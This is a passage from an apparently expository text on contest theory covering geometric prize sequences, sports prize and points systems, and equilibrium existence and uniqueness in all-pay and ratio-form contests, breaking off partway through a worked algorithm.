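The PGA Tour, the main men's professional golf tour in the United States, does not use a constant ratio. The top four finishers get 18.0, 10.9, 6.9 and 4.9 per cent of the purse, so the ratios of each prize to the one above it are 0.61, 0.63 and 0.71. The ratios continue to rise further down, and tenth place gets about 93 per cent as much as ninth, according to figures in *How should we score athletes and candidates* (Kondratev, Ianovski and Nesterov, 2019).

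The tour applies the same percentages to purses of different sizes, and under scale invariance only a constant ratio between successive prizes is locally consistent. Golf's ratios vary, so its prizes violate local consistency. For a single purse, the varying ratios wouldn't show this, since we could choose a function f that turns 18.0 into 10.9, 10.9 into 6.9, and so on. The golf table fits a proportional rule, but this is weak evidence for top consistency because any single list of decreasing prizes would fit one. A better test would be whether the ratios at the top stay the same when fewer players are paid.

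Golf also has a practical reason to avoid a constant ratio. Giving the winner 18 per cent in a large field would require a λ of about 0.82. Seventieth place would then get about $2 from a $10 million purse, while the tour's actual percentages give about $20,000.

Formula One comes closer to a geometric sequence. Petróczy and Csató (2019), in *Revenue allocation in Formula One*, list the payments to the ten teams in 2019, including $350 million that depended on finishing positions in the previous season. A geometric sequence with λ = 0.848 has the same total and almost the same first and last prizes:

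| Position | Actual payment ($m) | Ratio to position above | Geometric prize ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | – | 65.8 |
| 2 | 56 | 0.85 | 55.8 |
| 3 | 46 | 0.82 | 47.3 |
| 4 | 38 | 0.83 | 40.2 |
| 5 | 35 | 0.92 | 34.1 |
| 6 | 32 | 0.91 | 28.9 |
| 7 | 24 | 0.75 | 24.5 |
| 8 | 21 | 0.88 | 20.8 |
| 9 | 17 | 0.81 | 17.6 |
| 10 | 15 | 0.88 | 15.0 |

No payment differs from the geometric one by much more than $3 million. These payments made up only about a third of the $1,004 million total. Another $350 million was divided equally, and most of the rest went to particular teams as separate payments. Ferrari got $73 million for its long history in the sport, which brought its total to $205 million, more than the $177 million that the champions, Mercedes, received.

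### Geometric points systems

Many sports award points for each race and add them up over a season. Kondratev and colleagues show that a similar argument leads to geometric points. They start with the problem that disqualifying one athlete can reverse the order of two others. In the women's individual biathlon races of the 2013/14 World Cup, Gabriela Soukalová won both races. Nadezhda Skardino finished seventh twice and had 72 points, while Franziska Hildebrand finished thirteenth and fourth and had 71. If the organisers had disqualified Soukalová and moved everyone up a place, Hildebrand would have had 77 points and Skardino 76. That seems wrong, because Soukalová beat both of them in both races, so her results are no reason to prefer one to the other.

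To prevent such reversals, Kondratev and colleagues require that removing someone who won every race, or someone who came last in every race, leaves the order of the others unchanged. Their Theorem 4 shows that each gap between neighbouring scores must then be p times the gap below it, where p is constant. Starting from last place, the scores are 0, 1, 1 + p, 1 + p + p², and so on. When the winner of every race is removed, each remaining score s becomes ps + 1. Everyone's total is multiplied by p and increased by the number of races, so the order stays the same.

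Either requirement alone is very weak. Any decreasing list of points satisfies the one about losers, as long as the organiser drops the last score when there are fewer athletes. Similarly, top consistency allows any decreasing weights for prizes, and only adding the requirement about lower groups makes them geometric.

Adding the same number to every score doesn't affect the final ranking, but adding the same sum to every prize costs money. If p is above 1, the scores are equivalent to geometric prizes with λ = 1/p. But p = 1 gives equal steps between ranks rather than equal division, and p = 0 corresponds to loser-gets-nothing. The disqualification argument therefore doesn't by itself justify geometric prize money. Biathlon's organisers seem to treat points and prize money separately. In women's sprint races, Kondratev and colleagues find that the prize money is almost geometric, with p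 = 1.244 (λ of about 0.80), while the points are not.

### Prizes based on more than the final ranking

Suppose an organiser can measure performance, and three contestants score 4, 2 and 1. If prizes are proportional to scores, first and third place would divide a pooled $5 into $4 and $1, as before. This rule is consistent for every group and scale invariant, but is neither winner-takes-all nor equal division. It avoids the λ² = λ problem because each contestant keeps the same weight whoever leaves, whereas under a geometric rule third place gets a larger weight when second place leaves. However, prizes no longer depend on rank alone.

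Petróczy and Csató propose a similar method for Formula One, where each team has two cars. They count how often one team's cars finish ahead of another's over a season. In 2014, a Mercedes finished ahead of a Red Bull 61 times and behind one 14 times, a ratio of 4.36. They raise each ratio to a power α, take the geometric mean of each team's ratios, and divide the money in proportion to these means. With α = 0 all teams get the same amount, and a higher α makes the division more unequal, so α has much the same role as λ.

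The method doesn't depend on a points system. In 2013, Mercedes finished second and Ferrari third under the points system in use, but the one used from 2003 to 2009 would have reversed their order. The method's drawbacks are that the teams don't know the exact prizes in advance, the ratio is undefined if one team never beats another, and the split between two teams can depend on their results against everyone else.

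*The unfairness of the revenue distribution system* (Csató, 2022) uses European football to show that basing prizes on records from outside the contest can also create bad incentives. UEFA, the sport's European governing body, ranks the 32 clubs in each of its competitions by their results over ten years and pays part of the revenue accordingly. The lowest-ranked club gets one share, the next gets two, and so on up to 32 for the highest. Arsenal got 31 shares in the 2022/23 Europa League because Manchester United, who had a better record, also qualified. If Arsenal had lost to West Ham in May 2022, West Ham would have qualified instead of Manchester United, and Arsenal would have received a 32nd share, worth about €132,000.

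### What could determine λ?

The main weakness of the case for geometric prizes is that the axioms don't determine λ. An egalitarian can choose 0.95 and an elitist 0.05, and both choices satisfy the requirements of Corollary 6. *Intergenerational geometric transfers of income* (Algaba, Moreno-Ternero and colleagues, 2026) has the same gap in a different setting, where each generation keeps a fraction of its income and passes the rest to the next. Axioms that include a form of consistency lead to geometric rules, but they don't determine the fraction and even allow it to differ between generations.

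Further axioms may not help much. For points systems, Kondratev and colleagues find that some natural ones lead only to special cases. If anyone who wins more than half the races must win the title, p has to be infinite, so first places decide the title and lower places only break ties. If the same person must never come first under both the original and the reversed rankings, p has to be 1. For prizes, the strict versions of order preservation and endowment monotonicity exclude only the extremes, λ = 0 and λ = 1.

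Kondratev and colleagues recount an argument for halving by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If a voter's support for one candidate is x, support for the next could be anything from zero to x, so Laplace took the average, x/2. Applied to prizes, this argument would give λ = 1/2. But it assumes that every value in that range is equally likely and that we know nothing else about the contestants. If three performances are independent draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, their expected values from highest to lowest are 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which are equally spaced rather than halved.

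Performance data can replace such guesses. Kondratev and colleagues assume that the organiser values each extra unit of performance k times as much as the one before, and set the score for each rank to the average value of past performances at that rank. If neighbouring finishers are typically d units apart, each rank is worth k⁻ᵈ times the rank above, so λ = k⁻ᵈ. In golf, k = 1.4 per stroke closely matches the PGA Tour's prize money. With gaps of exactly one stroke, λ would be 1/1.4, or about 0.71. But golfers' scores are more spread out at the top than in the middle, which helps explain why the actual ratios aren't constant. In elite sprinting, the gaps are more even and a geometric sequence fits well.

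This approach still requires the organiser to choose k. Kondratev and colleagues use six men's 100-metre races from 2015 to calculate scores for the top three. The scores are 100, 73 and 59 if the organiser cares only about average times, and 100, 51 and 34 if a one-second improvement multiplies the value of a run by 100. A high k favours athletes who are occasionally exceptional over those who are consistently good. Galton's method avoids this choice by making prizes proportional to leads over the best loser, but it doesn't give a single λ either. The ratio is about 1/3 with two prizes, and the ratios are roughly 0.5 and 0.4 with three prizes and 100 competitors.

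An organiser could instead set a limit on inequality. Petróczy and Csató suggest choosing α this way, though the resulting inequality depends on how one-sided the season is. With geometric prizes, the organiser can calculate inequality beforehand from λ and the number of contestants. However, the same λ produces more inequality in larger contests. With λ = 1/2, the Gini coefficient is 0.38 for four contestants and 0.70 for ten. An organiser who raises λ as more people enter, to keep the coefficient constant, gives up local consistency. A limit on the winner's share is less affected by the number of contestants, since that share is close to 1 − λ in any large contest.

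An organiser choosing a points system might care most about suspense. In 1999 Emilio Alzamora won the 125cc motorcycle championship by one point without winning a race, while the runner-up, Marco Melandri, won five. A higher p makes such a result less likely but makes it easier to secure the title before the season ends. *A comparative study of scoring systems by simulations* (2021) estimates both risks from Formula One results and finds that the sport's current points system balances them well and that its historical systems are competitive with geometric ones. These results don't apply directly to λ, because λ divides the prize money for a single contest, where there is no title to secure early.

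Finally, the organiser could choose λ for its effect on effort. Kim and colleagues find that winner-takes-all draws the most effort when contestants can also choose how risky their performance is. In that case, the organiser would set λ = 0. Other assumptions about costs, ability and luck can favour a higher value, and any such calculation needs an equilibrium to predict effort.

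## When a contest has an equilibrium, and when it has several

If a contest has no equilibrium, the organiser has no prediction of effort to compare across prize sequences, and if it has several, there may be more than one prediction. Both problems can arise because prizes depend on rank, so a contestant's payoff can jump when a tiny increase in effort turns a tie into a win.

The standard proof that a game has an equilibrium does not apply when payoffs jump like this. It uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that some combination of strategies is a best response to itself if players can randomise and payoffs change continuously. With jumps, a player may not have a best response. If Bob chooses an effort of 40 in an all-pay contest for a prize of 100, Ann wants to choose slightly more than 40, but there is no smallest number above 40.

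### The all-pay contest between equals

The earlier argument that Ann and Bob have no pure equilibrium also applies to any number of equally able contestants competing for a single prize of 100. Whatever efforts they choose, someone with the highest effort would prefer to raise it slightly, lower it or choose zero.

Ann and Bob can both draw their efforts uniformly from 0 to 100, and Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1990), in *The All-Pay Auction with Complete Information*, prove that two equal contestants have no other equilibrium. A simplified version of their argument has four steps:

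1. Neither contestant chooses any particular positive effort with positive probability. If Bob chose exactly 40 one time in ten, Ann would gain about 10 by moving from just below 40 to just above it. She would therefore never choose an effort just below 40, and Bob could cut back slightly without losing more often.
2. There are no gaps. If Ann never chose an effort between 30 and 50, Bob would have no reason to choose one either, since 45 would win no more often than 30. Anyone choosing 50 could then drop to just above 30 with the same chance of winning.
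3. Both have an expected payoff of zero. They can't both choose zero with positive probability, because either could then add a sliver and avoid the tie. At least one of them therefore almost always loses when choosing an effort close to zero, and so has an expected payoff of zero. Their payoffs must be equal, because each could win for certain by slightly exceeding the other's highest effort.
4. Every effort x that they choose must therefore win just enough to cover its cost. If G(x) is the probability that the rival's effort is below x, then 100G(x) = x. This gives G(x) = x/100, the uniform distribution from 0 to 100.

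Each contestant puts in 50 on average, so total effort is 100, the value of the whole prize.

### Proving existence despite the jumps

Theorists can avoid the jumps by restricting effort to a finite list of levels, since a game with finitely many choices always has an equilibrium. They can then make the levels closer and closer together, but the resulting equilibria need not approach an equilibrium of the original game, as Olszewski and Siegel (2023) point out in *Equilibrium existence in games with ties*.

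Restricting effort to a few levels can also change the predictions. Suppose two contestants compete for a prize worth 2 and must choose whole-number efforts. If both choose 0, each gets 1 on average. A contestant who switched to 1 would win the prize for certain but still be left with 1 after subtracting the effort, so neither gains by switching. Both choosing 1 is also an equilibrium, as is one choosing 0 and the other 1. Total effort could therefore be 0, 1 or 2, whereas with continuous effort it is 2 on average. *Discrete Two Player All-Pay Auction with Complete Information* (2023) shows that such contests generally have several equilibria, and that payoffs can differ between them when the prize is worth an even number of units to at least one contestant.

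Philip Reny's 1999 theorem deals directly with jumps in payoffs. Its main condition, better-reply security, requires that whenever a combination of strategies is not an equilibrium, some contestant has an alternative strategy that pays strictly more, even if the rivals change their strategies slightly. The alternative must also pay more than this contestant would get if everyone's strategies were close to, but not exactly, the original combination.

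For example, suppose Ann and Bob both choose 40 for a prize of 100, so each gets 10 on average. If Ann's effort were slightly higher, she would get about 60 and Bob about −40. If Bob's were slightly higher, their payoffs would be reversed. In each of these cases, at least one of them gets 10 or less. That person could get 59 by choosing 41, even if the other's effort were slightly above or below 40.

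This condition is hard to check for mixed strategies, especially when abilities are private. Olszewski and Siegel therefore provide a simpler test for games where payoffs jump only at ties. In the example, Ann could get almost 60 if she alone broke the tie, and so could Bob if he alone did, for a total of almost 120. But only one of them can win, so their payoffs can add up to only 100 − 80 = 20. The test requires the first sum to be larger than the second whenever a tie matters.

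Olszewski and Siegel use this test to prove that all-pay contests have an equilibrium for any number of contestants, even if the prizes differ in size, and whether abilities are known or private. The result therefore applies to winner-takes-all, geometric prizes and loser-gets-nothing. The equilibrium may be mixed, and there may be more than one.

One important exception is a contest in which Bob has no use for the prize and so always chooses zero effort. Ann can win with any positive effort, so a smaller one is always better, but at zero she only ties. She therefore has no best response, and the contest has no equilibrium. *The Moroccan Public Procurement Game* (2025) describes an approach, introduced by Simon and Zame in 1990, that lets the tie-breaking rule adjust as part of the equilibrium. If ties go to Ann, she can win with zero effort, and the contest has an equilibrium.

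Similar methods work when contestants choose how risky their performance is, as in Kim and colleagues' model. *Distributional Competition* (2026) proves that an equilibrium exists when each contestant chooses a probability distribution of performance. In a symmetric equilibrium, no single performance level above zero has positive probability, so ties above zero never matter.

Siegel (2008), in *All-Pay Contests*, shows how to calculate contestants' expected payoffs without solving for their strategies, provided the prizes are identical. Suppose there is a single prize of 100, and a unit of effort costs Ann 0.5, Bob 1 and Cara 1.25. Even if sure to win, they would lose money by making more than 200, 100 and 80 units of effort respectively. Ann can guarantee a win by slightly exceeding Bob's limit of 100, which costs her about 50 and leaves her about 50 of the prize. Siegel proves that in every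 equilibrium Ann's expected payoff is exactly 50, and Bob's and Cara's are zero.

Siegel's model also allows head starts, and a large enough one can restore a pure equilibrium. If a firm's political connections are so good that its rivals can't profitably catch up, it wins a lobbying contest without investing anything, and they don't invest either.

In *Constructing Equilibria in All-Pay Contests with Applications to Competitions with Conditional Investments*, Siegel (2008) constructs the equilibrium for contests with identical prizes and one more contestant than prizes, and proves that no other equilibrium exists. Loser-gets-nothing is such a contest. The proof requires that the weakest contestant be strictly weaker than the others and that costs be smooth apart from a finite number of kinks.

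### Why three equal contestants have many equilibria

A contest with one prize and three or more equally able contestants has only one symmetric equilibrium but a continuum of asymmetric ones. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) describes all of them and corrects earlier work that had found only a finite number. In every equilibrium, at least two contestants randomise their effort over the whole range from zero to the value of the prize. Any other contestant may choose zero with some probability and otherwise an effort above some minimum b, which can be anywhere in the range.

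For example, suppose Ann, Bob and Cara compete for 100 and Cara's minimum positive effort is 25. She chooses zero half the time. Ann and Bob each choose an effort below x with probability x/50 for x up to 25, and √x/10 above that. If Cara chose an effort of 10, she would beat each of them with probability 0.2 and both with probability 0.04. She would win 4 on average at a cost of 10, so she has no reason to choose low positive efforts.

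Using the formulas of Baye and colleagues, we can calculate the average efforts for different values of b:

| Cara's minimum b | Ann | Bob | Cara | Total effort | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (symmetric) | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 100 | 60.0 |
| 25 | 35.4 | 35.4 | 29.2 | 100 | 60.2 |
| 100 (Cara stays out) | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 66.7 |

Total effort is the same in all these equilibria because every contestant has an expected payoff of zero. They win 100 between them, so their efforts must cost 100. Which equilibrium occurs therefore matters only if the organiser cares about something other than total effort, such as the best single entry. The average highest effort is 11 per cent higher when Cara stays out than in the symmetric equilibrium.

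Total effort can also differ between equilibria if costs are not linear. Suppose an effort of e costs e². The contestants' efforts still cost 100 in total, but total effort is 15 in the symmetric equilibrium and 13.3 if Cara stays out.

Total effort can differ between equilibria even with linear costs, if one contestant is stronger than several equal rivals. Suppose effort costs Ann half as much as it costs Bob or Cara. Total effort is 75 in an equilibrium where Bob or Cara stays out, and 72.4 in the one where Bob and Cara use the same strategy. Baye and colleagues give an example where several firms lobby for a monopoly and a consumer group, which has more at stake, opposes them. An official who keeps the lobbying money as bribes collects the most when only one firm lobbies against the consumer group.

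Prize rules are harder to compare when a contest has several equilibria. In the example where effort costs e², suppose another rule led to a total effort of 14. That is less than the total under winner-takes-all if all three contestants use the same strategy, but more than the total if Cara stays out.

Theorists often focus on the symmetric equilibrium, since identical contestants have no obvious way to decide who should stay out. However, Siegel notes that the continuum of equilibria disappears if the contestants are slightly unequal. If Ann is slightly more able than Bob, and Bob slightly more able than Cara, Cara stays out in the only equilibrium. In the example with costs of e², total effort would then be close to 13.3, not 15. A comparison between prize rules is therefore more convincing if it holds for every equilibrium, or if each rule has only one equilibrium, as Xiao proved for geometric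 and quadratic prizes.

### Pure equilibria in the ratio-form contest

Luck can remove the jumps by making the chance of winning change smoothly with effort. In a ratio-form contest, suppose one contestant chooses effort x while each of the other n − 1 chooses e. If the winner takes the whole budget V and a unit of effort costs 1, the first contestant's expected payoff is

Vxʳ/(xʳ + (n − 1)eʳ) − x.

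The power r measures how sensitive the result is to effort. The contestant's best effort satisfies the condition that a little extra effort raises the expected prize by as much as it costs:

Vr(n − 1)xʳ⁻¹eʳ/(xʳ + (n − 1)eʳ)² = 1.

In a symmetric equilibrium x = e, so the left-hand side becomes r(n − 1)V/(n²e). Each contestant's effort is therefore

e = r(n − 1)V/n².

With n = 2, r = 1 and V = 100, this gives 25, as in the earlier example with Ann and Bob.

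We also have to check that nobody would rather give up. Each contestant wins V/n on average, so the expected payoff is V/n − r(n − 1)V/n². This is at least zero only if r ≤ n/(n − 1). *The optimal prize structure of symmetric Tullock contests* (Schweinzer and Segev, 2008) proves that this condition is also sufficient. If an effort of e costs aeᵇ, the condition becomes r/b ≤ n/(n − 1), so the contest can be more sensitive when costs rise more steeply.

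With four contestants and a budget of 100, the limit is r = 4/3. At r = 1, each contestant chooses an effort of 18.75 and total effort is 75. At r = 4/3, each chooses 25 and total effort is 100. At r = 2, the formula gives 37.5 each, but each wins only 25 on average and would do better to choose zero. If everyone chose zero, any of them could win the whole prize with a tiny effort, so there is no symmetric pure equilibrium.

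If a pure equilibrium exists, it can be very robust. Ann and Bob would both gain if each chose 5 instead of 25, so they might use an intermediary, such as a cartel or platform, to choose their efforts. But Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, prove for broad classes of two-player contests that if each contestant's equilibrium effort is strictly better than any alternative, an intermediary that can't punish contestants for opting out can't sustain any outcome except the equilibrium.

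### How spreading prizes can restore a pure equilibrium

Schweinzer and Segev show that winner-takes-all draws the most effort from equally able contestants in a ratio-form contest, provided that a symmetric pure equilibrium exists under winner-takes-all. If none exists, the organiser can restore one by dividing the money into several prizes. Contestants then try less hard, so competing leaves them better off than giving up.

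To award several prizes, the organiser uses the ratio formula to choose the first-prize winner, then applies it to the remaining contestants for the second prize, and so on. With effort costs of aeᵇ, some prize sequence has a symmetric pure equilibrium with positive effort if and only if

r/b ≤ (n − 1)/(1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n).

With linear costs (b = 1), the highest possible values of r are:

| Contestants | Winner-takes-all | Best possible prize sequence |
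|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 2.40 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.77 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 4.67 |

Spreading the prizes makes no difference with two contestants, because only the gap between the two prizes affects effort, but it can make a large difference with more.

Schweinzer and Segev also explain how to find the prizes that draw the most effort. In a symmetric equilibrium, each contestant's effort can't cost more than V/n, because contestants would then lose money on average. The organiser starts with one prize, then tries two equal prizes, then three, until the cost of effort falls below this limit. The organiser then moves some money from the lowest prize to the higher ones to bring the cost back up to the limit.

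With four contestants, r = 2 and a budget of 100, one prize gives an effort of 37.5 per contestant, two equal prizes give 29.2 and three equal prizes give 18.1. The limit is 25. The method leads to prizes of 43.75, 43.75, 12.5 and 0, and each contestant then chooses an effort of exactly 25.

We can also use Schweinzer and Segev's formula for the effect of each prize on effort to test geometric prizes. With four contestants, λ = 1/2 allows a symmetric pure equilibrium only if r is at most 1.71. Raising λ increases this limit, but the limit stays below 2 for any λ below 1. The main obstacle is the last prize, which someone who gives up still receives. If the organiser pays only the top three and uses λ = 0.587, the prizes are about 51.8, 30.4, 17.8 and 0. Each contestant then chooses an effort of 25 even at r = 2, so in this case the organiser can graduate the prizes without losing effort.

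A contest with no pure equilibrium can still have a mixed one. Olszewski and Siegel cite a proof by Fu, Wu and Zu (2022) that equilibria exist for a class of contests in which the organiser awards several prizes one after another by this kind of lottery. As r increases without limit, the ratio-form contest approaches the all-pay contest, where equal contestants exert a total effort of V on average under winner-takes-all. In a very sensitive contest, spreading the prizes may therefore make effort more predictable without increasing the average total.

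Dividing the prize can have a similar effect when two contestants compete in several battles at once, such as firms developing several technologies. Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026), in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players*, model each battle as a ratio-form contest. If there are five battles and whoever wins the most takes the whole prize, a pure equilibrium exists for every difference in costs only if r ≤ 1/3. When r is higher, a weak enough contestant would rather withdraw. If the prize is instead divided in proportion to the battles each contestant wins, a pure equilibrium exists for any r up to 1, regardless of the number of battles or the difference in costs.

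### Noisy tournaments

In Lazear and Rosen's tournament, luck also smooths out the jumps, but a pure equilibrium still isn't guaranteed. If luck varies very little, a contestant can overtake many rivals at once with a small increase in effort, much as in an all-pay contest. The usual solution is to assume that luck varies enough, or that costs are convex enough, where convex means that each extra unit of effort costs more than the last.

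Drugov and Ryvkin (2026), in *Robust Tournaments*, give a precise version of this condition. If the density of luck has a single peak of height f, it is

2(n − 1)Vf² < c₀,

where c₀ is the slowest rate at which the cost of an extra unit of effort rises. The tournament then has exactly one equilibrium, which is symmetric and pure. For example, suppose four contestants compete for 100, an effort of e costs e²/2 (so that c₀ = 1), and luck follows the bell curve. The condition holds if the standard deviation of luck is above about 9.8.

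The same condition works for every prize sequence, so an organiser can compare sequences without worrying about which equilibrium contestants will play. It is sufficient but not necessary, so a tournament with less luck may still have a pure equilibrium. Adding luck to get one would give contestants less reason to try, because effort would have less influence on the ranking.

### Private abilities

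Contestants also may not need to randomise if they don't know each other's abilities. Ann can choose a definite effort based on her own ability, but Bob can't predict it because he doesn't know how able she is.

Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg (2021), in *Contest Design with Threshold Objectives*, state the equilibrium for any prize sequence. Contestants draw their abilities independently from the same continuous distribution between 0 and 1, and effort costs a contestant of ability a 1/a per unit. Moldovanu and Sela found the only symmetric equilibrium of this contest, and Chawla and Hartline later proved that there are no asymmetric ones. Let pⱼ(t) be the probability that someone of ability t finishes in rank j when abler contestants always finish higher. The equilibrium effort of a contestant with ability a is the sum over all ranks j of

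vⱼ × ∫₀ᵃ t pⱼ′(t) dt,

where pⱼ′(t) is the rate at which this probability changes with ability.

For example, suppose two contestants compete for a single prize of 100 and all abilities between 0 and 1 are equally likely. Someone of ability t finishes first with probability t, so p₁′(t) = 1 and the equilibrium effort of a contestant of ability a is 50a². To check this, suppose that contestant instead chooses the effort of someone of ability t. They win with probability t and their effort costs them 50t²/a, so their expected payoff is 100t − 50t²/a. This is highest at t = a, so nobody gains by imitating someone more or less able.

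Amann and Leininger (1996), in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Incomplete Information*, prove that a class of contests between two people whose abilities come from different distributions has exactly one equilibrium. They also show how such equilibria can approximate the equilibrium of a contest in which abilities are known. If abilities differ only slightly and remain private, each contestant can choose a definite effort that looks random to the other.

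The continuous distribution matters because it means two contestants almost never have exactly the same ability. With Baranski and Goel's finite list of ability levels, equally able contestants can meet, which is why they randomise.

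## A unique equilibrium for geometric and quadratic prizes

To compare values of λ, an organiser needs a single prediction of effort for each. Xiao proves that an all-pay contest between people of different, known abilities has exactly one Nash equilibrium if the prizes are either geometric or quadratic.

### The theorem

There are n contestants and n prizes, and contestant i's cost of scoring s is cᵢs. The theorem assumes that all contestants know each other's costs, that no two have the same cost per unit of score (0 < c₁ < c₂ < ... < cₙ), and that the prizes are either geometric or quadratic.

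Xiao defines geometric prizes from the bottom of the ranking upwards, with each prize α times the one below, so α = 1/λ. Prizes of 8, 4, 2 and 1, for example, have α = 2 and λ = 1/2. All n prizes must be positive, so λ lies strictly between 0 and 1. This excludes a list such as 51.8, 30.4, 17.8 and 0, which is geometric for the top three contestants but pays the last nothing.

The gaps between quadratic prizes shrink by equal amounts down the ranking, and the last prize can be zero. With three contestants there are only two gaps, so any three prizes are quadratic if the first gap is larger than the second, as with the geometric prizes 4, 2 and 1. With four or more contestants, no sequence is both geometric and quadratic.

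The theorem does not cover λ = 0 or λ = 1, but each also has a unique equilibrium when costs differ, as Siegel shows for winner-takes-all. An organiser therefore gets one prediction for each λ from 0 to 1. Xiao uses these predictions to study total effort and the grouping of pupils by ability.

### Earlier results for identical prizes

Clark and Riis (1998), in *Competition over More Than One Prize*, constructed an equilibrium for contests with several identical prizes and stated that it was the only one. Their proof relied on each contestant using an unbroken range of scores in every equilibrium. Siegel found that their argument for this step was wrong, although the conclusion is correct when costs are linear and no two contestants are equally strong.

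Siegel's own proof (*Asymmetric Contests with Conditional Investments*, 2010) does not assume unbroken ranges. He has a formula for each contestant's expected payoff when the prizes are identical, so he can start at a score of zero and work upwards. At each score, the payoffs and the strategies up to that score determine who competes just above it. An inactive contestant joins in when a slightly higher score would otherwise give them more than their equilibrium payoff. An active contestant drops out when keeping the others indifferent would require that contestant to choose the next scores with negative probability.

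A contestant can drop out and return more than once. Siegel gives an example with three contestants, two identical prizes and costs that rise faster at some scores than at others. The second and third contestants each skip a range of scores in the middle, and still do if the costs change slightly. If costs aren't smooth enough, an equilibrium can be much stranger. In another of his examples, one contestant's best scores form a Cantor set, which is what remains after removing the middle third of an interval, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever.

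Skipping doesn't occur with identical prizes if everyone's costs are multiples of the same function, as linear costs are. It can occur with linear costs if the prizes differ.

### Earlier results for equal prize gaps

Bulow and Levin (2005), in *Matching and Price Competition*, studied arithmetic prizes in the market for newly qualified doctors in the United States. Each hospital announces a salary, the hospital with the highest offer gets the best doctor, the next highest gets the second best, and so on. A hospital pays what it offered, whichever doctor it gets, so the salaries work like scores in an all-pay contest and the doctors are the prizes. The prizes are arithmetic because the doctors' abilities rise in equal steps, though some hospitals value each step more than other hospitals do. A hospital that values a step three times as much behaves like a contestant whose costs are a third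 as high.

Equal gaps make the equilibrium fairly easy to calculate, because passing a rival is worth the same whether it lifts a contestant from last place or into first. If the gap is d, a small increase in score gains d times the sum of the rivals' probability densities at that score. This gain has to equal the contestant's marginal cost. If k contestants are active at a score, and their marginal costs add up to C, the density of contestant i is therefore

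(C/(k − 1) − cᵢ)/d.

Bulow and Levin work through an example with three hospitals that value each step at 1, 2 and 3. In contest terms, the gap is 1 and the marginal costs are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. At the highest salaries, the formula gives a density of 1/2 for the strongest hospital and 1/3 for the middle one. The weakest hospital stays out of this range because its density would be negative. The strongest hospital uses up its whole probability over a range of length 2, which leaves the middle hospital with a probability of 1/3. The middle hospital spreads this over lower salaries, where it has a density of 1 and competes against the weakest, so that range has length 1/3.

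The lowest salary has to be zero, so the weakest hospital offers salaries between 0 and 1/3, the strongest between 1/3 and 7/3, and the middle one across both ranges. The weakest offers zero five times out of six. With more hospitals, each competes only against others of similar strength. In a market with 100 hospitals, the strongest competes with those ranked 87 to 99 and always beats the rest.

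Bulow and Levin conclude that this equilibrium is unique, but Siegel thinks their proof does not rule out irregular equilibria in which the set of active contestants keeps changing within arbitrarily small ranges of scores. *Matching and price competition* (González-Díaz and Siegel, 2013) extends the model to other costs and finds that if hospitals have different linear costs, they may no longer compete only with similar hospitals.

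Neither approach works directly for geometric or quadratic prizes. Siegel needs to know the payoffs to start from the bottom, and his formula for them requires identical prizes. Bulow and Levin can start from the top because each contestant uses an unbroken range of scores, so a contestant drops out only after using up all their probability. With unequal gaps between prizes, a contestant can skip a range of scores, the highest score can differ between contestants, and the payoffs aren't known in advance.

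### An example in which the weakest contestant skips a range

Xiao illustrates the problem with prizes of 4, 1 and 0 and marginal costs of 4, 6 and 7. Call the contestants Ann, Bob and Cara, from strongest to weakest. Suppose two rivals are below a given score with probabilities G and H. Beating both is worth 4 and beating only one is worth 1, so the expected prize at that score is

4GH + G(1 − H) + H(1 − G) = G + H + 2GH.

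In equilibrium, this minus the cost of the score has to be the same at every score a contestant uses, and no higher anywhere else. The table gives the probability that each contestant chooses a score no higher than the one in the first column:

| Score | Ann | Bob | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.571 |
| 0.053 | 0 | 0.373 | 0.891 |
| 0.343 | 0.625 | 0.789 | 0.891 |
| 0.571 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

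Cara chooses zero 57 per cent of the time. Between 0 and 0.053 she competes with Bob for second place. She never chooses a score between 0.053 and 0.343. All three compete from 0.343 up to the top score of 4/7, or about 0.571. Ann never chooses a score below 0.053.

A contestant who chooses the top score is certain to win 4, so Ann's expected payoff is 4 − 4 × 4/7 = 1.71, Bob's is 4 − 6 × 4/7 = 0.57, and Cara's is zero. (Xiao's figures of 1.72 and 0.58 are what one gets by rounding the top score to 0.57 first.)

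Cara's payoff is zero at each end of the range she skips. At a score of 0.053 her expected prize and her cost are both 0.37, and at 0.343 they are both 2.40. In between, she would lose money. At a score of 0.2, for example, she would beat Ann with probability 0.32 and Bob with probability 0.58. Her expected prize would then be 1.27, less than her cost of 1.40.

This happens because the first prize gap is three times the second. At a score just above 0.053, Cara would probably lose to at least one rival, so passing the other would usually gain her only the small prize. Her expected prize money would rise by about 5.2 per unit of score, while her cost would rise by 7. Near 0.343, she would beat each rival more often than not, so passing one more would often bring the first prize, and her expected prize money would rise by about 8.8 per unit. She would start to recover her losses at about 0.2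 and break even at 0.343.

A player can also skip a range of scores when the prizes are geometric. If the prizes are 4, 2 and 1 (λ = 1/2) and the marginal costs are 4, 6 and 7.5, the top score is 0.4 and the expected payoffs are 2.4, 1.6 and 1. Cara chooses a score of zero 60 per cent of the time and never chooses one between 0.049 and 0.207.

### The algorithm

Xiao's algorithm begins with the two strongest contestants and adds the others one at a time. In the example with prizes of 4, 1 and 0, it works as follows:

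1. Ann and Bob compete on their own for the prizes of 4 and 1. Bob would pay up to 3 to move from second place to first, and his marginal cost is 6, so the top score is 0.5. Ann chooses uniformly between 0 and 0.5. Bob chooses zero a third of the time and is otherwise uniform over the same range.
2. Cara then chooses her best response to these strategies. A score just above zero would beat Bob a third of the time, for a payoff of 0.33. A score of 0.5 would win the first prize and cost 3.5, for a payoff of 0.5. Everything in between is worse than one of these, so she chooses 0.5.
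3. Cara is the weakest contestant and can't keep a payoff of 0.5 in equilibrium. The algorithm shifts the other two contestants' scores up by 0.5/7 = 0.071, which costs her exactly 0.5 more to match. The top score becomes 0.571.
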